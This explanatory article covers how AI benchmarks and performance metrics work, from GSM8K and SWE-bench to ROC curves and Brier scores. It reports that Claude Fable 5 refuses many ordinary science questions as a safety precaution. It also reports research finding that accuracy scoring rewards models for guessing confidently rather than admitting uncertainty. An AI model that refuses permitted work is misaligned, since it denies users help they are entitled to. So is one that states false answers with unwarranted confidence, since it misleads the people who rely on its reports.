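# Benchmarks and performance measures in artificial intelligence, and how they differ from regulatory measurement

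## What a benchmark is and what it is used for

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers give the same tasks to several AI systems, score the answers by the same rule and compare the results. Companies quote the scores when they release a new model, academics use them to support claims of progress, and government bodies have begun to consult them when judging a system's risk. These groups need different things from a score, so one that is useful to one group can be nearly useless to another.

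Definitions of a benchmark vary a little. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a dataset and a metric that a research community has adopted as its shared standard for comparing methods, which excludes a test that only its inventor uses. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, defines it as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon, without requiring that a community has adopted them. Measurement specialists call the phenomenon the construct, meaning an ability or property that nobody can observe directly, and they call the individual questions items. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, uses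 "evaluation" for one set of tasks, and notes that other people call this a benchmark and reserve "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing.

### Construct, task and metric in GSM8K

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school arithmetic word problems. The benchmark's construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is exact match.

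Researchers cannot observe reasoning directly, so GSM8K tests it through math word problems that take two to eight steps and need little beyond addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every one. The difficulty lies in chaining the steps, because one early mistake makes the final answer wrong. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which describes a large collection of tests for language models, gives a typical problem in which a girl sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the solver must find the total. Half of 48 is 24, so the answer is 72. Hired contractors wrote the problems, other contractors solved them, and a problem entered the collection only if the two answers agreed. Cobbe and colleagues, who created GSM8K, estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems still contain errors that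 make them unusable, so even a flawless solver might lose a percentage point or two.

Exact match compares only the final answer with the reference answer. If the reference answer is 72, a system that answers 71 gets no credit, however sound its working. Solutions that reach the right number by faulty reasoning get full credit, and Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some do. But exact match is easy to apply and leaves no room for a marker's opinion, which is probably why 81% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed use it at least in part.

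Another team could have made different choices. It might test mathematical reasoning with proofs graded by mathematicians, and the systems might then rank in a different order. Construct validity is the extent to which a score is evidence about the construct in the benchmark's name, and it is a concern for any benchmark named after a broad construct.

### Test sets, baselines and leaderboards

Cobbe and colleagues divided GSM8K into 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems. Developers may use the training problems however they like, but they use the test problems only for scoring. Setting aside part of the data for testing is called the holdout method. It is needed because a system that has stored the answers can score perfectly without any skill that carries over to new problems. Early researchers in pattern recognition had few examples and often designed and tested a program on the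 same ones, according to the textbook chapter *Datasets* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan.

The arithmetic behind a score is short. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the average error of a system $f$ on $n$ test items as

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an item, $y_i$ its reference answer and $\ell$ the metric. Under exact match, $\ell$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so a system that misses 450 of 1,000 problems has an average error of 0.45 and an accuracy of 55%. Researchers usually want to know the expected error, which is the average over all the problems of that kind that the system might be given. The test result estimates it well if the developers did not use the test items to build the system, the items are independent draws from a single population of problems,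 and there are enough of them.

A score of 55% is hard to interpret without a baseline to compare it with. Cobbe and colleagues used fine-tuning as their baseline. They continued training a GPT-3 model on the GSM8K training problems, then took one answer from it per test problem. In their new method, verification, the model wrote 100 candidate solutions to each problem, a second model estimated how likely each was to be correct, and the system submitted the top-rated one. With verification, a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion. People can also serve as a baseline. OpenAI gave a test from GSM8K to a small sample of children aged nine to twelve, who scored 60%, while the company's new system scored 55% on the same problems.

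A leaderboard is a public list of such comparisons. Yann LeCun, who helped create the MNIST benchmark of handwritten digits, kept an informal one on his personal website. According to *Datasets*, its entries in February 1999 ranged from a simple linear classifier, with an error of 12.0% on the test set, to a neural network with 0.7%. Researchers call the best result on a benchmark the state of the art, and a new method usually has to beat it, or come close with fewer resources, to get attention. Freiesleben and Zezulka count the leaderboard as part of the benchmark, along with the problem, the split dataset and the metric. That makes sense for competitive research, but a benchmark can also be used without a leaderboard, as when someone runs GSM8K on a single system and never publishes the result.

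### From speech tests to language models

AI benchmarks descend from tests that buyers used to choose computers. Raji and colleagues recount that from 1962 buyers could consult standard reports on how different machines performed on prototype tasks, and that by 1976 the US government was running mock programs on computers as part of its procurement.

Benchmarking came to AI in the mid-1980s, when many funders were holding back because AI researchers had promised more than they could deliver. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, proposed stricter testing to address this, and the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), prepared shared speech data and test procedures. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) set out the rules for the first round. Teams at Carnegie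 Mellon University and the company BBN ran their speech recognisers on sets of 100 recorded sentences. The organisers had reserved about half of the recordings for testing, and they forbade the teams to tune their systems by repeatedly going over the test sentences. A sentence counted as correct only if the system got every word right and added none, and sentences that the system could not parse still counted in the total. Visitors also read sentences aloud in the laboratories, and the systems recognised between three and five of these in half an hour.

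Shared tests changed how researchers worked. The linguist Kenneth Church recalled that researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year began to test themselves every hour. Sources disagree about how the tests affected funding. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says that poor results on the 1987 benchmark helped cause a long funding drought, while *Datasets* says that the drought came before the tests and that the tests got speech research funded again. The order of events in *Datasets* fits better with Wayne's reasons for proposing the tests.

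The best-known success came in image recognition. From 2010 the organisers of the ImageNet challenge ran a yearly competition on about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, in which everyone used the same training data and the same held-out test set. They ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the true label was missing from a system's five best guesses. The winning error in 2010 was 28.2%. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto, later known as AlexNet, lowered it to 16.4%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) lists the 2012 entries from Oxford and Xerox at 27.0% and 27.1%. Because the test set was shared, easier pictures could not explain the gap, and neural networks soon became the dominant method in the field. By 2017 the winning error was 2.25%, and the organisers retired the classification contest, according to *Introduction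 to Computer Vision* (2026).

Models entered in ImageNet only classified images, but a language model can attempt almost any task that can be put into words, so testers began combining many benchmarks into suites. GLUE and SuperGLUE combined several tests of language understanding, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* includes GSM8K as one test among many. The audience for benchmark results also grew. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt describes chief executives telling shareholders their company's result on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions.

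Benchmark scores go out of date quickly. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their fine-tuning results that a model would need about 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K, some 57,000 times as many as the largest model they had tried. In 2023 *TinyGSM* reported more than 80% with small language models. The extrapolation had assumed fine-tuning on the original training problems, but the later team trained on synthetic problems that a larger model had written, and added a verifier. In late 2026 the leading systems solve school word problems easily, prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. New benchmarks for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appear and are beaten "with clockwork regularity", according to Quanta Magazine.

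### Ranking, describing and deciding

People use a benchmark score to rank methods, to describe what a system can do, or to decide whether anyone may use the system.

Ranking methods is the least demanding use of a benchmark. If two methods are tested on the same items under the same conditions, a clearly higher score is evidence that one is better, even if the scores mean little on their own. Hardt treats rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks, because the order of models has tended to carry over from one dataset to another while the scores have not. In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or had decided against using them. The interviewees were comfortable using benchmarks for this kind of comparison, and the academics among them generally thought public benchmarks suitable for tracking research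 progress.

A description needs more support, because saying that a system "can do multi-step mathematical reasoning" goes beyond the 1,000 test problems. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the logic as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that the measurements $M$ on a set of models $F$ justify an inference $I$ only together with further assumptions $A$. Here the assumptions include that word problems cover what people mean by mathematical reasoning, and that a different test of the same ability would give a similar result. *Datasets* objects even to the modest claim that "the state of the art accuracy for image classification is 95%", since the figure depends heavily on which images the testers chose. A narrower description is easier to defend. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define the construct precisely before running a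 test, because the definition limits what they may later claim.

Deciding whether to use a model requires considering the consequences of its mistakes. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a policymaker may choose a weather forecasting model by its score on WeatherBench, a benchmark for global forecasts, only if the score reflects the consequences of the decisions that people will base on the forecasts. A model with the lowest average error could still be the wrong choice if it did badly on storms. The decision-maker also needs an acceptance threshold, a level of performance that counts as good enough, and a leaderboard does not provide one.

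Companies and governments rely partly on benchmarks and related tests when they make major decisions about releasing models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced draft guidance in January 2026, presents good evaluation practice as an aid to procurement but warns that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective. The product and policy staff whom Hardy and colleagues interviewed often found benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions, including benchmarks they had built themselves for a specific task. They also said that a low score can stop a deployment but a high score does not guarantee one.

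A benchmark score can show that one method is better than another without showing that a system is good enough to use. OpenAI's 55% on GSM8K in 2021 was nearly twice the accuracy of the fine-tuned baseline, which was good evidence that verification was the better method. But if a school had considered letting the same system mark arithmetic homework, it should have refused. The system got 45 problems in 100 wrong, while the children in OpenAI's sample got 40 wrong, so it would have made more mistakes than the pupils whose work it was marking. Even if the system had scored 95%, the school would have had to find out whether its own exercises resembled the test problems, and how much harm a wrong mark does to a child who had the right answer.

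## The main kinds of benchmark

Benchmarks differ in where the items come from, who can see them, and who or what judges the answers. Six designs cover most of what developers report: fixed public questions, hidden items, refreshed items, items chosen because current models fail them, votes between two answers, and agent tasks. These designs overlap; for example, a benchmark that tests agents can also keep its items secret. Most of the newer designs are meant to correct some weakness of fixed public questions.

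### Fixed public question sets

GSM8K and GPQA Diamond are both of this kind, and developers still quote GPQA Diamond in 2026. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, and the organisers selected those that other specialists could answer but most educated outsiders got wrong, even when they could search the web. A tester sends the model each question with its four options and compares the chosen letter with the answer key. Random guessing scores about 25%.

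Writing such questions takes expert time, but running them requires few resources. Anyone can download the set, repeat a company's measurement and dispute a particular answer. Because the questions are public, they can also end up in training data, and a set that never changes eventually becomes too easy. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic's 2026 models scored 94% on GPQA Diamond. Anthropic considers the benchmark saturated, meaning that leading systems' scores are too similar to distinguish between them.

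Even on a multiple-choice test, the score can depend on how the tester handles refusals. Claude Fable 5 refuses many science questions as a safety precaution, and the testing firm Vals AI let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer those instead. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the two models together scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, but counting the refusals as failures gave 55.56%. The lower figure describes what a user of Fable 5 alone would get.

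### Hidden items

If a tester never publishes the items, it is much harder for a developer to train on them. The developer gives the tester the model, or access to it over the internet, and gets back a score.

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures how efficiently an AI system works out the rules of games it has never played. The foundation calls its main test set semi-private because it does not publish the games but must send them to a developer's servers to test a model that runs there. Results also depend on the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that, on the same day in September, OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with a neutral harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. Hiding the games guards against memorised answers but does not make test conditions equal, so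 a comparison between companies needs the neutral figure.

Such tests can also be expensive. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that one ARC-AGI-3 run cost $20,700 for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2%, and $25,100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8%.

Secrecy also creates a problem of trust, because developers want to protect their commercial models and testers their questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an attempt at Google DeepMind to address this by testing proprietary models in cryptographically secure environments.

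### NIST's AITE programme

The US government now runs its own hidden-item programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which NIST announced on 27 July 2026. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* contrasts its sequestered data with the open data behind many public leaderboards. Participation is voluntary. According to the road map (NIST, 2026), a data provider contributes an original dataset that nobody else can access and a meaningful task to perform on it, and a model provider submits a model. NIST runs the model on the data and publishes its score under the model's name, with a measure of uncertainty. The data provider learns how well the top models perform its task, and the model provider learns how its model compares with others on data that none of them trained on.

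AITE started with three tests, all of which give the model images and text and ask for text back. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists their sizes:

- **Quantum dots** (641 trials). These are tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons. The model looks at part of a measurement plot and gives the probabilities that it shows two dots, one dot or none. NIST compares these with experts' labels.
- **Human genome** (10,000 trials). The model sees a picture of a small region of the genome and a list of variants, and must decide whether all of the variants were correctly identified.
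- **Public safety video** (3,000 trials). The model sees three frames from a video and says whether they give evidence of a public safety event.

NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives first scores for one unnamed example model. On the genome test, its average error rate was 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.549 to 0.572. This measure averages the false-alarm and miss rates, so the model did worse than tossing a coin, which would give 0.5. Evidently, a general-purpose model can accept the input and produce well-formed answers without any skill at the task, which a laboratory would want to know before relying on one.

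NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases to on the order of hundreds of tasks. For now, NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting a model to perform similarly on new data and tasks, and say that a published result is not an endorsement. Another drawback of hidden data, in AITE as in ARC-AGI-3, is that outsiders cannot look for wrong reference answers and depend on the tester to find them.

### Refreshed tests

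A tester can also keep replacing the items instead of hiding them. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared. A tester can then score a model only on problems newer than its training data, so the model cannot have memorised them.

Dates can also help check whether memory is raising scores on an existing set. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, designed their collection of software faults so that new ones could be added with little human work. They compared scores on faults from before and after the start of 2023, and Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older faults and 4.23% of the newer ones. The small gap suggested that memory was not helping much, although a moderate effect would have been hard to detect with so few successes.

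A current example is Terminal-Bench-Science, which a Stanford-led group describes as a continuous benchmark that will change as AI does. Scientists contribute workflows from their own research, and version 0.1 has 70. The best system at launch, Claude Opus 5, completed 30% of them. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

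Refreshing a benchmark requires somebody to keep writing or collecting items for as long as the benchmark lasts. It also makes scores harder to compare over time, because a model that scores 40% on one version and 35% on the next may have been given harder tasks. Testers can rerun old models on the new version, but only while those models are still available. Perhaps for these reasons, many sets that could be refreshed never are. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that half of the software faults that models are asked to fix in the most popular version of SWE-bench dated from 2020 or earlier.

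### Tests built against current models

When leading models can already answer nearly every question, an organiser can build a benchmark from only the questions they get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in 2025, is an example. Specialists in many fields submitted questions with short, checkable answers. The organisers first tried each question on several leading models, discarded any that the models could answer, and sent the rest to expert reviewers. The final set has 2,500 questions. A second language model usually marks each response by checking whether its final answer agrees with the reference answer.

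This bought some time. R&amp;D World (2026) lists Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 59.0% in June, or 64.5% when the model could use tools.

The filter also tends to keep questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Suppose that specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong reference answers, and that the models solve 80% of the 950 sound ones. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190. If no model gives any of the wrong reference answers, all 50 bad questions survive, and their share rises from 5% to 21%. Expert review after the filter is supposed to remove them, so the quality of the benchmark depends heavily on that review.

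This kind of difficulty also depends on which models the organisers used. A new model that fails on different questions will score higher than its general ability would suggest. A low score at release mostly reflects how the organisers chose the questions, and later improvement is more informative.

### Arenas

Many requests, such as those for a tactful letter or a holiday plan, have no reference answer that a user could write down in advance. Users can still say which of two attempts is better, and arenas collect these judgements.

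Researchers at Berkeley started Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor types any request, and the site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side without the models' names. The visitor votes for one answer, calls a tie or says that both are bad, and only then sees which models wrote them. The site had gathered about 240,000 votes by early 2024. A formula turns the wins and losses into one rating per model, so models can be ranked even if they have never been compared directly.

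Visitors write the questions, so new ones keep arriving and reflect what people currently ask. But each vote carries little information. If people prefer one model 55% of the time, it takes around 400 votes between the two to distinguish that preference clearly from chance. Visitors also rarely check facts, so a wrong answer that is confident and well laid out can beat a correct but plain one.

Firms can also recruit people to grade models' output. Artificial Analysis uses human graders for AA-3D, which measures how well models build interactive 3D scenes. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra led with a rating of 1318, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 1271.

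### Agent tasks and SWE-bench

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to what happens. Testers usually give it a container to work in, which is an isolated software environment that holds a whole project. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes harnesses that take a model through tens or hundreds of tool calls per task, with grading that may need a second container and another language model as judge.

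Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench, the best-known example, to resemble a programmer's job more closely than earlier coding tests, most of which asked for a few self-contained lines. They drew its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Users report faults in posts called issues, programmers propose changes in pull requests, and a project's maintainers merge the changes they accept. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the software behaves as intended. They then ran those tests before and after each change and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

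OpenAI later paid for a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks for vague issues and unfair tests, and the new version consists of the 500 tasks that passed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) discusses several of these tasks, including one about a small fault in Django, a framework for building websites.

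A user had noticed that Django's login function made a needless database query when nobody had supplied a username. A model attempting the task receives the text of the issue and Django's code from before the repair, but not the tests.

**The patch.** In the harness that Vals AI uses, the model's only tool is a command line, which it can use to search the code for the login function, open the right file, edit it and run code to see what happens. Finding the code to change is often most of the work. The projects in SWE-bench average 438,000 lines of code, and the programmers' own solutions change about 33. Here, Django's programmers added two lines that make the function stop at once if the username or password is missing. Some websites log people in by e-mail address, and the function has to look for that address before it can conclude that there is no username. If a model inserted the same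 two lines one step too early, none of those people could log in.

The tester applies the model's patch to the original code and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests passed before the patch and should still pass, which guards against damage such as the broken e-mail login. The model resolves a task only if every test passes, but its patch need not resemble the programmers' solution. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks the model resolves.

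In 2023 the best model resolved 1.96% of the full SWE-bench set. On the 500 Verified tasks, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* ranks Claude Opus 5 first in September 2026, with 97.0%. Each task cost $1.29 and took about ten minutes, so a complete run cost about $645. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because it is saturated. The harness also affects scores. Claude Opus 4.8 got 88.6% with the plain command line and 85.8% with Anthropic's own coding product.

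Automatic tests make the scoring objective, but programmers wrote them to check one particular change, so they can reject a different solution that is also correct. In a task from the Pylint project, the tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 Verified tasks that one of its models often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated 5% to 10%. Flawed tasks are overrepresented among the failures for the same reason that they survive adversarial filtering. If OpenAI's count is right, a score of 97% is suspiciously high, and the most likely explanation is that models had seen some of the published repairs during training.

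OpenAI at first recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models, which would cost more than collecting them from GitHub.

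Another agent benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, has a model operate a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, so repeating such a run several times takes a long time as well as money.

### Which question each kind can answer

The scores in this table come from different dates in 2026 and are not comparable with one another.

| Kind | Example and leading score | Question it can answer |
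|---|---|---|
| Fixed public set | GPQA Diamond, 198 questions: 94% | How does a model do on a known set of questions that anyone can rerun? |
| Hidden items | ARC-AGI-3: 62.7% with the neutral harness | Does the skill hold up on items that the developer could not prepare for? |
| Refreshed items | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, 70 tasks: 30% at launch | Can a model deal with items newer than its training data? |
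| Built against current models | Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions: 59.0% without tools | How much progress have models made on questions that earlier ones failed? |
| Arena or human rating | AA-3D: rating of 1318 | Which model's output do people prefer? |
| Agent tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks: 97.0% | Can a model, with a given harness, finish a job that software can check? |

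## Measures for answers that are right or wrong

GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench all measure accuracy, the share of items a system gets right. Accuracy is a sensible summary when every mistake matters equally, but often some mistakes are much worse than others. In cancer screening, missing a cancer does more harm than sending a healthy person to a specialist. Other metrics separate the two kinds of mistake or give them different weights, and they can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

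### The four outcomes

Suppose that a program examines photographs of moles and flags people who may have melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person falls into one of four groups:

| | Has melanoma | Does not have melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP), or false alarm |
| **Not flagged** | False negative (FN), or missed case | True negative (TN) |

Sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers usually call recall, is the share of people with melanoma whom the program flags. Specificity is the share of people without melanoma whom it does not flag, and precision is the share of flagged people who have melanoma. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, an average that stays close to the lower of the two, so a program gets a high F1 only if both are high.

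Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, discuss a skin cancer app with a claimed "99.8% accuracy". Because melanoma is rare, a program can reach such a figure without analysing the photographs. Suppose 20 people in 10,000 have it. A program that flags nobody misses all 20 but is right about the other 9,980, so its accuracy is 99.8%. A second program, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, finds 18 of the 20 cases but also wrongly flags a tenth of the healthy people, or 998.

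| Measure | Formula | Flags nobody | 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 99.8% | 90.0% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 90% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 100% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 50% | 90% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined | 1.8% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0% | 3.5% |

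The useless program's accuracy is almost ten points higher than the second program's, but its balanced accuracy is forty points lower, because balanced accuracy gives the 20 people with melanoma as much total weight as the 9,980 without it. The error rate that NIST reports for its human genome test is one minus balanced accuracy. Even the second program has a very low F1 score, because F1 ignores true negatives, which here are the 8,982 people the program correctly classified as not having melanoma.

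A precision of 1.8% means that only one flagged person in 56 has melanoma. Precision depends on the population as well as the program. In a clinic where 2,000 of 10,000 patients had melanoma, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 1,800 true positives and 800 false alarms, and precision would be 69%. Anyone comparing the precision of two products therefore needs to know how common the disease was in each test set. Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on how common the disease is, but they can change with the kind of case. For example, the moles that doctors refer to a clinic are probably harder to judge than those of the general public.

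### Weighing missed cases against false alarms

To choose between the two programs, a health service has to decide how bad each mistake is. Let a missed melanoma cost as much as $k$ false alarms. The program that flags nobody then costs $20k$, and the other costs $2k + 998$. The second is cheaper when

$$18k > 998, \quad \text{that is, when } k > 55.4$$

The break-even value of $k$ is the number of false alarms for each case found, about 55. If a missed case is as bad as 20 false alarms, flagging nobody is as harmful as 400 false alarms, and using the second program is as harmful as 1,038. If a missed case is as bad as 100 false alarms, the totals are 2,000 and 1,198. An undetected melanoma can kill, while a false alarm usually leads to an appointment, perhaps a biopsy, and some anxious days, so many people would put $k$ well above 55. A service with very few dermatologists might reasonably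 hesitate to use the program, because a thousand unnecessary appointments would delay treatment for other patients.

Choosing any such number is ethically controversial because, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, it assumes one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health system. But anyone who selects a program by accuracy still makes this choice, setting $k$ to 1, because accuracy counts both mistakes equally. F-scores also contain a weighting, set by a parameter called $\beta$ that shifts the emphasis between precision and sensitivity. Its effect is non-linear, so an outsider would struggle to work out what value judgement a given $\beta$ expresses.

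Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics Reloaded*, argue that the choice of metric should depend on how the system will be used. Their consortium of 73 experts in biomedical image analysis and related fields developed its recommendations through repeated rounds of surveys and workshops. In one of their examples, a doctor planning radiotherapy needs a program that outlines structures in images exactly, whereas a biologist tracking cells may care mainly about where the centre of each cell is. The same neural network could do both jobs, but the two users should score it differently. The consortium also warns against choosing a metric because it matches the formula used in training, and generally recommends several complementary metrics, since one rarely covers everything that matters. The EU's AI Act similarly requires developers of high-risk systems to justify their metrics in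 writing.

For cases with unequal costs, Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend expected cost, which is the calculation above divided by the number of people. They also include net benefit, a measure popular in clinical prediction that puts benefits and harms on one scale. With $n$ people, it is

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{FP}{n}$$

If $k$ is 100, the second melanoma program has a net benefit of about 8 per 10,000 people, which is equivalent to finding eight melanomas with no false alarms. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero.

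### Decision thresholds and the ROC curve

Most classifiers do not produce a plain yes or no. They give each person a score, and the developer or user chooses a decision threshold above which the program flags someone. Lowering the threshold finds more cases and raises more false alarms. One melanoma program might perform as follows at three thresholds, again with 20 cases among 10,000 people:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found | False alarms |
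|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 99% | 12 | 100 |
| Middle | 90% | 90% | 18 | 998 |
| Low | 95% | 70% | 19 | 2,994 |

The best threshold depends on $k$. Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds six more cases but adds 898 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a missed case counts for more than about 150 false alarms. Lowering it from middle to low finds one more case and adds 1,996 false alarms. For values of $k$ between about 8 and 150, the high threshold is the best of the three and is also better than flagging nobody. A health service that put $k$ at 100 would be right to prefer the 90% program to no program, but would do better still by raising the threshold.

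The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the results at every threshold. It plots sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate, which is one minus specificity, on the horizontal axis. The three settings above are the points (1%, 60%), (10%, 90%) and (30%, 95%). Random scores would give a diagonal line, and a perfect program's curve would pass through the top left corner.

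AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Joining the three points and the two corners with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.94.

Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend AUROC as the default measure across thresholds, partly because it does not depend on how common the condition is. That makes it useful for comparing classifiers tested on different populations, but it does not show the number of false alarms per case found. The program's AUROC would be 0.94 in both the general population and the clinic, but its precision at the middle threshold is 1.8% in the general population and 69% in the clinic.

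AUROC also includes thresholds that nobody would use. In this example, nearly three-quarters of the area lies where the false-alarm rate is above 30%, which would mean sending at least 3,000 people in 10,000 to a dermatologist. Two programs can have equal AUROCs even though one is much better at false-alarm rates that a hospital could accept. A buyer should ask for sensitivity and specificity at the threshold that will be used.

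### Calibration and the Brier score

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer divided every score by ten, the AUROC would stay the same, but a patient told of a 5% risk instead of 50% would make different decisions. Maier-Hein and colleagues therefore distinguish discrimination, the ability to tell the classes apart, from calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage.

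Calibration matters whenever someone uses a probability to weigh possible harms. If a missed melanoma is as bad as 100 false alarms, flagging everyone whose probability of melanoma is above 1 in 101, or about 1%, gives the lowest expected harm. This holds only if a score of 1% means a 1% chance of melanoma.

The Brier score measures the quality of stated probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

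$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Suppose that two language models answer the same ten questions and both get the same eight right. Model A states 80% confidence in every answer and model B states 99%. Their accuracy is identical, but their Brier scores differ:

$$A:\ \frac{8(0.2)^2 + 2(0.8)^2}{10} = 0.160 \qquad B:\ \frac{8(0.01)^2 + 2(0.99)^2}{10} = 0.196$$

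Model B gains a little on each right answer and loses more on each wrong one. A user who relied on its stated confidence would check almost nothing and accept both mistakes.

The Brier score reflects both discrimination and calibration, and it too can mislead when events are rare. A program that gave all 10,000 people a 0.2% risk of melanoma would be perfectly calibrated on this population and have a Brier score of 0.002, which looks excellent, but it would not help a doctor decide whom to examine. A Brier score is informative only when compared with the score of a forecast that assigns everyone the average risk.

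### Why accuracy rewards guessing

A language model can also decline to answer. Accuracy scores "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason models keep producing confident falsehoods, known as hallucinations. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p$ when it answers and 0 when it abstains, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right improves its expected score. Students have the same incentive to guess on an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers.

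Kalai's team, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, examined ten prominent benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers use such scores when choosing data and training methods, so the incentive to guess can affect the finished model. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the work, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

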